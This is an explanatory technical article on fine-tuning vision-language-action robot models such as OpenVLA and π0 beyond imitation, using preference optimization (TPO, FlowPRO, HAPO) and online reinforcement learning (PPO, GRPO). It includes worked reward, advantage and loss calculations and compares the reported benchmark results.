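# Preference optimization and reinforcement fine-tuning of vision-language-action models

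## What is a vision-language-action model, and why train it beyond imitation?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control (teleoperation). The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

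A robot that has only copied demonstrations has no experience of its own mistakes. Researchers have therefore added reinforcement fine-tuning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks itself and training uses a reward to favor the attempts that went well. There are several ways to do this, and which are practical depends heavily on how the model produces actions.

### Two ways to produce an action

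OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, generates robot actions the way a language model generates text. Each action is a list of seven numbers, which give a change in the position and tilt of the robot's hand and a command to the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each number in the training data into 256 equal bins, leaving out the extremes so that a few unusual movements do not stretch the range. Each bin replaces a rarely used token, or word fragment, in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA. The model outputs each action as seven tokens, and it learned to do so by training on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations to predict the next token, as language models ordinarily do.

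Before a language model picks a token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The probability of an OpenVLA action is the product of the probabilities of its seven tokens, so finding it doesn't require running the model again. If each chosen token had a probability of 0.5, the whole action would have a probability of 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

The π0 family comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) attach an "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of 3 billion. The expert outputs the next 50 actions at once, called an action chunk, as continuous numbers instead of bins. Speed was one motive. Dexterous work needs up to 50 motor commands a second, according to the company's announcement, *π0* (2024), while OpenVLA runs at about 6 actions a second on a good consumer graphics card. In the company's tests,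 π0 scored 0.971 out of 1 on the easiest table-clearing task, against 0.343 for the better of two OpenVLA versions. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the action format, because the two models also have different backbones and only π0 outputs chunks.

The expert generates its chunk by flow matching, which moves random noise step by step towards a plausible action. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk a and a random chunk z of the same size, and mixes them:

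x(τ) = τ·a + (1 − τ)·z, with τ between 0 and 1.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network sees x(τ), the images and the instruction, and learns to output the direction a − z, which leads from the noise to the action; the loss is the squared error. Take a single motor command. If the demonstrated value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the direction is 1.0, the halfway point is 0.3, and moving on from there at speed 1.0 for the remaining half of the time ends at 0.8. (The π0 paper prints the direction with the opposite sign, but its rule for generating actions only works with a − z.)

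To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the learned direction v in ten steps:

x(τ + 0.1) = x(τ) + 0.1·v(x(τ), o),

where o stands for everything the robot observes, the instruction included. Different noise can end in different actions. If demonstrators went round a cup sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the model can do either, whereas a network that predicted a single best action would tend to average the two and hit the cup.

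The ten steps produce a chunk but do not give its probability. The probability density at that chunk depends on how much the flow squeezed or stretched the space along the way, so log p(a | o) = log p(z) − ∫ div v dτ, where div v measures the local stretching. For a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, a chunk of 50 actions holds 700 numbers, so the stretching happens in 700 dimensions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *π_RL* that calculating the density this way is inaccurate when the model takes only a few steps, and that once the noise is drawn, the path has no further randomness with which to explore.

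This difference determines which training methods are practical. Several standard methods make good actions more probable and bad ones less probable, and they need each action's probability as an input. OpenVLA provides that probability, but π0 requires a workaround. Chen and colleagues add noise at the intermediate steps so they can compute each step's probability. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces the missing probability with the change in the flow-matching loss. The two families have since become slightly less distinct, because π0.6, a later member of the π0 family, learns to predict both tokenized and continuous actions during training.

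### Why copying is not enough

Developers adapt both kinds of model to a new robot or task by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training to copy demonstrated actions. OpenVLA's loss is the sum of −log π(aₜ | oₜ) over every step t of every demonstration, where π is the policy, oₜ the observation and aₜ the demonstrator's action. For π0, the flow-matching loss replaces −log π(aₜ | oₜ). Both losses cover only situations that the demonstrator reached.

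The robot will reach situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the gripper comes down a centimetre to the left of where a person would have put it, nudges the carrot, and the carrot rolls. If no demonstration shows a gripper beside a rolling carrot, the next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess leads to a situation even less like the demonstrations. This is called compounding error. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state that a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps, because there are T chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to T steps. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, the worst case is 10 mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.1 if the slips were independent.

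Imitation errors can grow faster when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some control problems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances. The proof covers any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data and produces a policy that responds smoothly, with either no randomness or only simple noise. In their simulations, action chunks and diffusion (a close relative of flow matching) both eased the problem, which may be part of why π0's design works. However, they built the simulated system to be hard, and they also prove that plain imitation does fine when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

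One remedy within imitation learning is to include mistakes and recoveries in the training data. Black and colleagues train first on a large, uneven mixture of data and then on polished demonstrations, reasoning that polished data alone rarely shows a recovery. Ross and colleagues go further with DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learner's own policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training set. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the task length T rather than T², but an expert must be available to give those answers. Scale has not eliminated the problem. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) still describes robot policies that often cannot recover by themselves once they have drifted from familiar situations.

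Pure imitation also limits performance because a model can at best match its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π*0.6*. The people who give those demonstrations by operating a robot remotely tend to be slow. Training a model to do better requires some measure of how well an attempt went.

### Reward, return and advantage

One attempt at the carrot task gives a trajectory, or rollout: the full sequence of observations and actions, ζ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T). The reward rₜ is a number for what happened at step t. In a pick-and-place study of OpenVLA, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, gave 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. The return is the sum of the rewards over the attempt,

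R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T,

where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, and with the grasp rewarded once, an attempt that puts the carrot on the plate returns 1.1, one that lifts the carrot and drops it returns 0.1, and one that misses returns 0.

The value function V(o) is the average return the policy collects from situation o onwards. Suppose the gripper is hovering over the carrot and the policy continues from there ten times. In five runs it grasps the carrot and places it on the plate, for a return of 1.1 each. In two it grasps the carrot but drops it, for a return of 0.1 each. In the other three it closes beside the carrot and gets nothing. The value of hovering is then (5 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.57.

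The advantage says how much better an action turns out than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation:

A(o, a) = Q(o, a) − V(o),

where Q(o, a) is the average return after taking action a in situation o. Closing around the carrot returns 5.7 / 7 ≈ 0.81 on average, so its advantage is 0.81 − 0.57 = +0.24. Closing beside it has an advantage of 0 − 0.57 = −0.57. Weighted by how often the policy does each, the two cancel to zero, as they must. A robot cannot replay every moment ten times, so in practice a second network learns V, and the trainer estimates the advantage from one attempt by looking N steps ahead:

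A(oₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N.

A good grasp gives an immediate reward of 0.1 and leads to a state with a value of 5/7 ≈ 0.71, so the estimate is again 0.1 + 0.71 − 0.57 = 0.24. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the learned V.

Most methods also hold the new policy close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced or the one that collected the data. The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the distance between them:

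D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a | o) · log [π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)], summed over the actions a.

Training then maximizes the expected return minus β times this distance. If the reference policy closes around the carrot 70% of the time and the new one does so 95% of the time, the distance is about 0.20 and the expected return rises by 0.20, from 0.57 to 0.77. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.02, so the change is worthwhile, but at β = 2 the penalty is 0.40, which outweighs the gain. The penalty is there because the recorded attempts carry little information about behaviour far from the policy that made them, so a large step would rely on poor estimates.

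### Three methods and the people in them

Trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO) compares two whole attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better attempt more probable relative to those in the worse one. In online reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model practises the task. After each batch of attempts, training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, while limiting how far each update can go. Advantage-conditioned fine-tuning, which Amin and colleagues use under the name RECAP, trains the model on recorded actions labelled by whether they were better than usual, then gives it the "better than usual" label when it has to act. This is ordinary supervised training with one extra input and needs no action probabilities, which Amin and colleagues give as a reason for using it with a flow-matching model.

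The methods use human judgement at different points, and sometimes hardly at all. People could rank attempts for TPO, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *GRAPE*, found ranking by hand too expensive and generated the rankings automatically. A "preference" in TPO therefore need not come from a person. PPO needs a reward, which in simulation comes from a program that checks where the carrot is and on a real robot may come from a person who marks the attempt as a success or a failure. RECAP uses such success labels too, along with corrections from an operator who watches the robot and takes over by teleoperation when things go wrong. The training treats every corrective action as better than usual.

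### Simulators and success rates

Much of this work happens in simulation, where a dropped carrot costs nothing. Three names recur:

- LIBERO, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, is a set of 130 household-style tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, designed to study robots that learn one task after another.
- SimplerEnv, from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, imitates two real robot set-ups closely enough to rank policies trained on real data (the average correlation with real success rates was 0.924 on one of the robots).
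- ManiSkill, whose third version Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *ManiSkill3*, describe, runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, at up to 30,000 frames a second, which suits methods that need huge numbers of attempts.

Papers usually score these models by success rate and report improvements in either percentage points or relative terms, which are easy to confuse. If a robot puts the carrot on the plate in 40 of 100 attempts before training and 60 afterwards, the gain is 20 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. A second robot that goes from 4 successes to 8 has a relative gain of 100% but still fails in 92 of 100 attempts. Similarly, a fall from 80% in familiar conditions to 60% in new ones is a loss of 20 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms.

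Both usages can occur in a single paper. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beats the Octo model by 131.72% in SimplerEnv. This must be a relative gain, since a success rate can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. On a real robot, they describe 67.5% against 50% as a "17.5% improvement", which is a difference in percentage points. The relative gain is 35%.

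## How does preference optimization train a robot on whole trajectories?

Preference optimization trains a policy on comparisons between attempts, so the attempts don't need numerical scores. The usual version, direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from language models, where it makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Zhang and colleagues extended DPO to whole robot trajectories in November 2024. Their system, GRAPE, trains OpenVLA with the resulting method, trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO).

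### From rewards to comparisons

The derivation starts from the problem of maximizing reward minus the KL penalty, now for whole trajectories ζ:

E[r(ζ)] − β·D(π ‖ π_ref).

This problem has a known solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for language models:

π*(ζ) = π_ref(ζ) · exp(r(ζ)/β) / Z.

The best policy is the reference policy with each trajectory made more or less probable according to its reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference policy might do. Solving for the reward gives

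r(ζ) = β·log[π*(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)] + β·log Z.

A reward therefore corresponds to a log-ratio between two policies. DPO treats the log-ratio of the policy being trained as a reward and adjusts the policy until this implicit reward agrees with the recorded preferences. This means it doesn't need a separate reward model.

The link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the preferred trajectory ζ_w beats the rejected trajectory ζ_l at

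P(ζ_w beats ζ_l) = σ(r(ζ_w) − r(ζ_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Substituting the log-ratios for the rewards and taking the negative logarithm produces the TPO loss:

L = −log σ(β·[Δ(ζ_w) − Δ(ζ_l)]), where Δ(ζ) = log[π(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)].

Z has dropped out because both rewards contained the same β·log Z. That only happens if the two attempts share an instruction and a starting state, since Z depends on how well the reference policy does from there. Suppose β is 1, a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If the reference policy succeeds 90% of the time when the carrot is close and 10% of the time when it is at the edge of the table, log Z is 0.93 for the close carrot and 0.16 for the far one. A success from either start earns the same reward of 1, but the matching log-ratios are 0.07 and 0.84. A comparison of log-ratios across the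 two starts would mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference in quality. (The GRAPE paper writes Z as a function of the trajectory, but then it could not cancel.)

The last step splits the trajectory. Its probability is a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses. The world responds in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its part cancels in the ratio and leaves a sum over steps:

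Δ(ζ) = Σ log[π(aₜ | oₜ, q) / π_ref(aₜ | oₜ, q)], where q is the instruction.

OpenVLA supplies every term directly. Strictly, the derivation holds only if actions have predictable effects, because a policy determines the robot's actions but not everything that follows, such as whether a carrot rolls.

### What one pair does to the policy

If β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratios sum to +0.6 for the preferred attempt and −0.4 for the rejected one, the difference is 1.0. Multiplying by β gives 0.1, and σ(0.1) is 0.525, so the loss is −log 0.525, or about 0.644. At the start of training, when both sums were zero, the loss was log 2, or about 0.693.

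The next update pushes up the log-probability of every action in the preferred attempt with a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 0.525) = 0.0475, and pushes down the log-probability of every action in the rejected attempt with the same weight. Suppose that in the rejected attempt the robot reached for the carrot perfectly, grasped it, carried it towards the plate and let go too early. TPO penalizes the perfect reach with the same weight as the early release. Likewise, it rewards a clumsy second grasp in a successful attempt with the same weight as the other actions in that attempt.

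Some of these errors cancel out. If the robot also reached well in the preferred attempt, training raises the probability of that movement from one attempt and lowers it from the other, so the net effect is mostly to make the early release less likely. This cancellation requires many pairs, or pairs that differ in only a few places.

Step-wise DPO applies the same loss to a pair of single actions from the same state. This assigns credit precisely, but it requires knowing which action was better, and a robot cannot easily try two different actions from the same physical state.

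### How GRAPE ranks attempts

In GRAPE, the robot attempts each task five times. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Other vision models locate keypoints, such as the centers of the grape and the bowl. GPT-4o then writes a short Python function for each stage that turns the positions into a cost. For the grasping stage this can simply be the distance between the gripper and the grape. The overall score of an attempt is

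R = 0.01·log π(ζ) + 0.01·exp(−(C₁ + C₂ + …)) + 2·S,

where π(ζ) is the policy's own probability of producing the attempt, C₁, C₂ and so on are the stage costs, and S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each task become a pair. Zhang and colleagues describe TPO as aligning the policy with human preferences, but people's part is mainly to choose the objective, the prompts and the weights.

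With those weights, the costs would almost never change a ranking. The sample cost functions in the paper never return a negative number, so the exponential term cannot exceed 1 and adds at most 0.01 to the score, while a success adds 2. Yet when the researchers removed the costs, average success in SimplerEnv fell from 43.1% to 36.8%. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave 34.6%. The ranking clearly mattered, but the printed formula does not explain why the costs mattered so much. The code may have scaled the terms differently.

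The preference data were also scarce. On the real robot, the researchers collected 75 attempts at 15 tasks and kept 30, one pair per task. The earlier supervised fine-tuning used 320 demonstrations.

### What GRAPE achieved

The real-robot test gave each model ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. Four tasks were in-domain, and the rest tested five kinds of generalization. All the models in the table started from OpenVLA.

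| Test | Tasks | SFT | Step-wise DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 4 | 45% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Visual (new backgrounds and distracting objects) | 8 | 35% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Subject (unfamiliar objects) | 4 | 25% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Action (different movements) | 7 | 24.3% | 30% | 35.7% |
| Semantic (reworded instructions) | 4 | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Language grounding ("left", "right") | 3 | 20% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
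| All | 30 | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

The overall lead of 18 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning is large for 300 trials, but some of the rows are much weaker evidence. The semantic gain, for example, is two extra successes in 40 attempts. The name "action generalization" also overstates how new the tasks were, since five of the seven involve pressing buttons or knocking things over, and the demonstrations included both. Only the two towel-folding tasks required a new kind of movement, and TPO succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts at those.

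In SimplerEnv, average success was 29.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 33.7% after step-wise DPO and 43.1% after TPO. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, TPO raised success from 28% to 43% on in-domain tasks, from 32.7% to 40.7% with unseen objects, from 29.5% to 41.8% with unseen sizes and shapes, and from 28% to 47% with reworded instructions.

The abstract reports relative gains of 51.79% on in-domain tasks and 58.20% on unseen ones. The in-domain figure averages the relative gains on the real robot, where success rose from 45% to 67.5% (22.5 percentage points), and in simulation, where it rose from 28% to 43% (15 points). The figure for unseen tasks does not follow exactly from the published tables. Across all unseen tasks, success rose from about 30% to 48% on the real robot (roughly 17 points) and from about 30% to 43% in SimplerEnv (roughly 13 points).

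Changing the cost functions changes what the robot learns to favor. A version of GRAPE that penalized collisions reduced the collision rate from 53.3% to 29.8% on the real robot and from 66.5% to 46.0% in simulation. It succeeded less often than the version trained for task completion (54.3% versus 58.5% on the real robot). A version trained for shorter paths needed about 11% fewer steps, but on the real robot it collided slightly more often than the original model.

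### Preference losses for flow-matching policies

TPO requires action probabilities, but computing them exactly during training takes too much computation to be practical for flow models such as π0, according to *FlowCPO* (2026). Robotics researchers have borrowed a substitute from work on image and video generators. A network that accurately predicts the flow towards an action chunk is likely to generate that chunk, so a low flow-matching loss can stand in for a high probability.

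Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, use this substitute to train π0 and π0.5. Let ℓ(a) be the flow-matching loss on chunk a, averaged over random noise and mixing times. The implicit reward of the chunk is then

r(a) = (β/2)·[ℓ_ref(a) − ℓ(a)].

Suppose the reference policy has a loss of 0.50 on both chunks, and the policy in training has a loss of 0.40 on the preferred chunk and 0.55 on the rejected one. With their β of 3.5, the implicit rewards are 1.75 × 0.10 = 0.175 and 1.75 × (−0.05) = −0.088. Their difference is 0.263, so the preference loss is −log σ(0.263), or 0.57.

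This is an approximation. In the diffusion version, the error comes from a bound on the likelihood, and the average over noise also has to be estimated. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws one noise sample and one mixing time for each example and uses them for both chunks and both policies, so some of the random variation cancels.

The alternative is to add noise to the flow, as in *π_RL*. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution, and multiplying the steps' known densities gives the probability of one path to the action (*Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies*, 2026). *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the log-probabilities of these steps across all the chunks to try to score the whole trajectory.

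Inserting the flow-matching loss directly into DPO can produce a policy that rarely succeeds. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried it on a task in which a two-armed robot inserts cosmetics containers into a holder. After one round of training, the robot succeeded in 13% of trials, and in 5% when the containers started in unfamiliar positions. This happened because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected actions. Rewards of −100 and −200 give the same loss as +50 and −50, although in the first case the policy has moved away from both actions. In the experiment, the implicit reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100.

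To remedy this, RPRO adds two terms to the loss. One is smallest when each implicit reward is zero, which keeps the policy near the reference, and the other trains the policy to keep imitating the preferred action. Success on the same task was then 94% from familiar positions and 91% from unfamiliar ones. Imitating the preferred actions without any contrast gave 90% and 75%, so using the rejected actions raised success by 4 points in familiar positions and 16 in unfamiliar ones. Contrast plus imitation, without the term that limits the implicit rewards, gave 87% and 70%, worse than imitation alone.

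Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a different problem. Many robots keep moving while the model computes the next chunk of actions, so the camera image it was based on is out of date by the time the chunk is ready. The researchers ran a frozen copy of the model on recorded demonstrations, once with an old image and once with a later one. They then trained the policy to prefer the chunk from the later image while seeing only the old one. On LIBERO, this raised the average success rate of GR00T N1.7, another VLA, from 74.2% to 85.8% across several delays. Training the model to copy the later-image chunks achieved most of that gain. The preference loss did better than copying by 2.9 points on average and by 7.4 points at the longest delay.

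### Where later preferences come from

In the delay experiment, the label came from a timestamp, without anyone judging the two chunks or a robot executing them. Zhu and colleagues note that the preferred chunk is not necessarily better in every pair.

In FlowPRO, people provide the preferences. An operator watches the robot and, when it is about to fail, makes it rewind to a moment before the mistake. A headset displays the earlier camera image so that the operator can put the objects back in place. The operator then demonstrates the right movement by teleoperation. The failed segment and the correction start from the same state, as the derivation of TPO requires. To create more training examples, software draws smooth curves from points along the failed path back to the corrected one. Neither the operator nor the robot performed the preferred actions at those points. The researchers collected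 between 90 and 161 pairs per task over three rounds.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, consider matched pairs infeasible on real robots because a robot cannot undo its actions. The rewinding procedure partly solves this, but it takes a person's time at every mistake. Their method, HAPO, avoids pairs. When an operator takes over, HAPO labels the robot's previous ten actions as bad, and it treats the operator's corrections and the robot's other actions as good. Training raises the probability of good actions and lowers that of bad ones, measured against how far the policy has moved overall.

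HAPO also accounts for how far a predicted action token is from the correct one. A token one bin away produces almost the right movement, but the usual loss does not distinguish it from a token 200 bins away. HAPO therefore converts the tokens back into movements and weights each example by how far the predicted movement is from the example's. Good actions get more weight when the prediction is far from them, and bad actions get more when it is close.

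In four simulated tasks with OpenVLA, HAPO raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. TPO reached 41.5%, and step-wise DPO fell to 37%. The DPO result is weak evidence about learning from real mistakes, since the researchers made its rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own predictions. With π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, TPO lowered success from 68% to 48% on one task and from 64% to 52% on another, while HAPO raised it to 76% and 74%. On a real insertion task, TPO raised OpenVLA's success from 65% to 75% and HAPO raised it to 85%, but each 10-point gap is only two successes in 20 trials. Xia and colleagues chose TPO's examples by when the operator intervened, so their results do not test GRAPE's way of ranking attempts.

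The human's correction can also be compared with an action the robot never takes. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) pairs ten steps of a person's correction with ten steps that π0.5 proposes for the same situation, which gives a matched pair without rewinding. The resulting preference model then steers π0.5's actions during use, while π0.5's weights stay frozen. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the policy, and trains a scorer with about 80,000 parameters on outcomes, corrections or closeness to demonstrations. The gains on five benchmarks were small, at 1.3 to 2.3 points.

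Whole attempts can also be hard for people to compare, because one may be faster and the other safer. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single overall preference hides such trade-offs. Comparing short segments can be harder still, because one may show the robot picking up a fork and the other show it placing a cup. In the paper's method, annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 38 percentage points more often than policies trained on success labels or single preferences. The method trains a reward model and then conditions the policy on its scores, so the gain may not carry over to TPO.

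Vision-language models can make such comparisons more cheaply. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) prompts a model to compare two videos of the same task and answer that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The model is instructed to analyze the second video first, to counter a bias towards whichever comes first. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models often decline to choose when the difference is hard to see. Its system selects pairs that the model should be able to tell apart, which wastes fewer queries. But this also leaves fewer comparisons between attempts that look nearly alike, even though a few millimetres can separate success from failure in precise tasks.

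### Credit and trajectory length

Weighting every step equally matters more as tasks get longer, because the training signal from a long pair of attempts fades before the policy has learned much about any single action. With β at 0.1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to about a tenth of its initial value once the two summed log-ratios differ by 30. If each attempt lasts 30 steps, the policy can reach that difference by raising the log-probability of each preferred action by 0.5 and lowering that of each rejected action by the same amount. This makes each preferred action about 65% more probable. If each attempt lasts 300 steps, a change of 0.05 is enough, which makes each preferred action only about 5% more probable.

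Length can also skew the comparison, because a failed attempt often runs until time is up. If it lasts 300 steps and the successful one lasts 50, training pushes the probability of six actions down for every one it pushes up. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) write TPO with an average over steps instead of a sum. This gives the two attempts equal total weight, but each action in a long attempt counts for less, and the good and bad actions within it still count the same.

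FlowPRO provides the most direct test of replacing whole-trajectory comparisons with smaller ones. After three rounds on four two-armed tasks, TPO succeeded in 87% to 95% of trials, depending on the task and on whether the model was π0 or π0.5. RPRO, which compares chunks at individual states, succeeded in 92% to 99% and beat TPO by 3 to 7 percentage points in every case. The researchers attribute the gap to the diluted signal and to limited memory, which forced TPO to train on only a sample of the states in each trajectory. RPRO also includes the imitation term and the limit on implicit rewards, which may explain part of the gap.

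Xu and colleagues divide each trajectory into stages and compare those. In a pick-and-place task, the stages are reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Their method compares two attempts at a stage only if the previous stage succeeded, so a failed placement doesn't count against a good reach. It also penalizes poor performance within a stage, measured for example by the robot's average distance from the object while reaching. The method needs hand-written rules for where each stage begins, based on signals such as contact with the object or the object's height above the table. A simulator supplies these signals exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them. The full method reached 98.0% in SimplerEnv and 96.4% in ManiSkill3, although these figures include later training with online reinforcement learning.

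*Temporal GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in online reinforcement learning with a single reward per attempt, where a robot that fails at the first grasp can receive the same signal as one that fails just before the end.

### When the pairs go out of date

A recorded pair shows the mistakes of the policy that produced it. Suppose training has stopped the robot from letting go of the carrot too early, but it now holds on too long. No pair in the dataset covers the new mistake, and more training on the old pairs can make it worse. The log-ratios are still easy to compute, but they are for attempts that the current policy would rarely make.

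Zhang and colleagues deal with this by collecting new attempts after each round of training. In SimplerEnv, the average success rate was 43.1% after the first round, 44.8% after the second and 44.9% after the third, so nearly all the gain came from the first set of pairs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also collect new pairs each round, and they use the previous round's policy as the reference. From the second round on, 70% of each training batch comes from the newest pairs, 15% from older pairs and 15% from the original demonstrations. The older data are meant to keep the robot from returning to mistakes it had already stopped making.

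Ma and colleagues go further and use only attempts by the current policy. The policy makes a group of attempts from the same starting state with the same instruction, so the normalizing term cancels as it does in TPO. Each attempt gets a target share of the group's probability according to its reward, and training moves its actual share toward that target. Two successful attempts that take different routes get equal targets, so training favors keeping both routes. Training still applies a single correction to every decision in an attempt, so fresh data do not solve the credit problem.

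Preference optimization is convenient because it can learn from a fixed set of recordings, but collecting fresh attempts also takes away some of that convenience. The convenience matters less where a simulator makes practice easy, and in the OpenVLA study by Liu, Gao and colleagues, PPO outperformed DPO.

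## How does online reinforcement learning update a vision-language-action model?

Online reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own latest attempts, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### One cycle of PPO

Each cycle starts with a batch of runs. When Chen and colleagues trained π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO, 64 simulated robots working in parallel did eight runs each, for 512 runs per cycle. The policy picks actions at random, weighted by the probabilities it gives them, because it can only discover a better movement by trying it. The computer stores every observation, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to each action.

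The value function, or critic, then helps turn the rewards into advantages. PPO usually does this with generalized advantage estimation:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ).

Each δ measures how much better one step went than the critic expected. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage estimate depends on what happened later. In the carrot example, with γ = 1, the good grasp again has δ = 0.24. If we treat the rest of the attempt as a single step starting from a value of 0.71, that step has δ = 1.0 − 0.71 = 0.29 if the robot places the carrot and δ = −0.71 if it drops it. With λ = 0, the grasp has an advantage of 0.24 either way, which is correct only if the critic's estimates are. With λ = 0.95, the value Chen and colleagues use, its advantage is 0.52 after a placement and −0.43 after a drop. A good grasp can get a negative advantage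 because of a later mistake, but over many attempts its advantage averages 0.24.

Next, PPO compares the policy in training with the one that collected the batch:

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o).

Training maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

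At the first update, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. Suppose a few updates later, each of the seven tokens in OpenVLA's grasp has become 3% more probable. The ratio for the whole action is then 1.03⁷ = 1.23. With an advantage of 0.24, the unclipped term is 0.295 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.24 = 0.288. PPO uses the clipped term because it is smaller. That term doesn't change with the policy, so the grasp stops contributing to the update.

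For the grasp that misses the carrot, with an advantage of −0.57, clipping takes effect once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the miss has become more probable instead, with a ratio of 1.3, the smaller term is the unclipped 1.3 × (−0.57) = −0.74, so training still lowers its probability. Clipping removes the incentive to take an improvement too far but still allows training to correct a mistake. Updates from other actions can still push the ratio above 1.2, so clipping doesn't strictly limit it.

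After one or more passes over the batch, the trainer discards it and collects another. This avoids outdated preference pairs but requires new attempts in every cycle.

### A PPO recipe for OpenVLA

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues published a recipe for running this cycle on OpenVLA with one graphics processor. Their critic is a small three-layer network attached to OpenVLA's language model. It takes the model's internal state at the first action token and outputs the value of the situation. Giving the critic its own copy of the language model produced similar rewards, but made training 35% slower and increased memory use from 44.4 GB to 81.3 GB. To save more computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

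The published OpenVLA checkpoint did poorly on the researchers' task, so they first trained it to copy 140 demonstrations from a motion planner and a smaller robot policy. This warm-up roughly halved the reinforcement learning needed, although the model eventually performed about as well without it. They also made only one pass over each batch. Extra passes didn't improve the results and increased training time almost in proportion to their number.

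Training took about 42 hours on a single Nvidia A100. The resulting policy succeeded in 93.8% of attempts under training conditions, compared with 78.1% for supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 demonstrations. The gap was wider with unfamiliar objects or starting positions.

### Comparing attempts within a group

PPO depends on its critic, which starts out inaccurate. In Chen and colleagues' ManiSkill runs, success fell at first and recovered as the critic's estimates improved. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from language-model training, does without a critic. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and attempt i gets the advantage

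Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the return. Every action in the attempt gets this same advantage, and the ratio and clipping then work as in PPO. If six of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets +0.58 and each failure −1.73. GRPO therefore has the same credit problem as TPO, since a perfect reach in a failed attempt gets −1.73 too.

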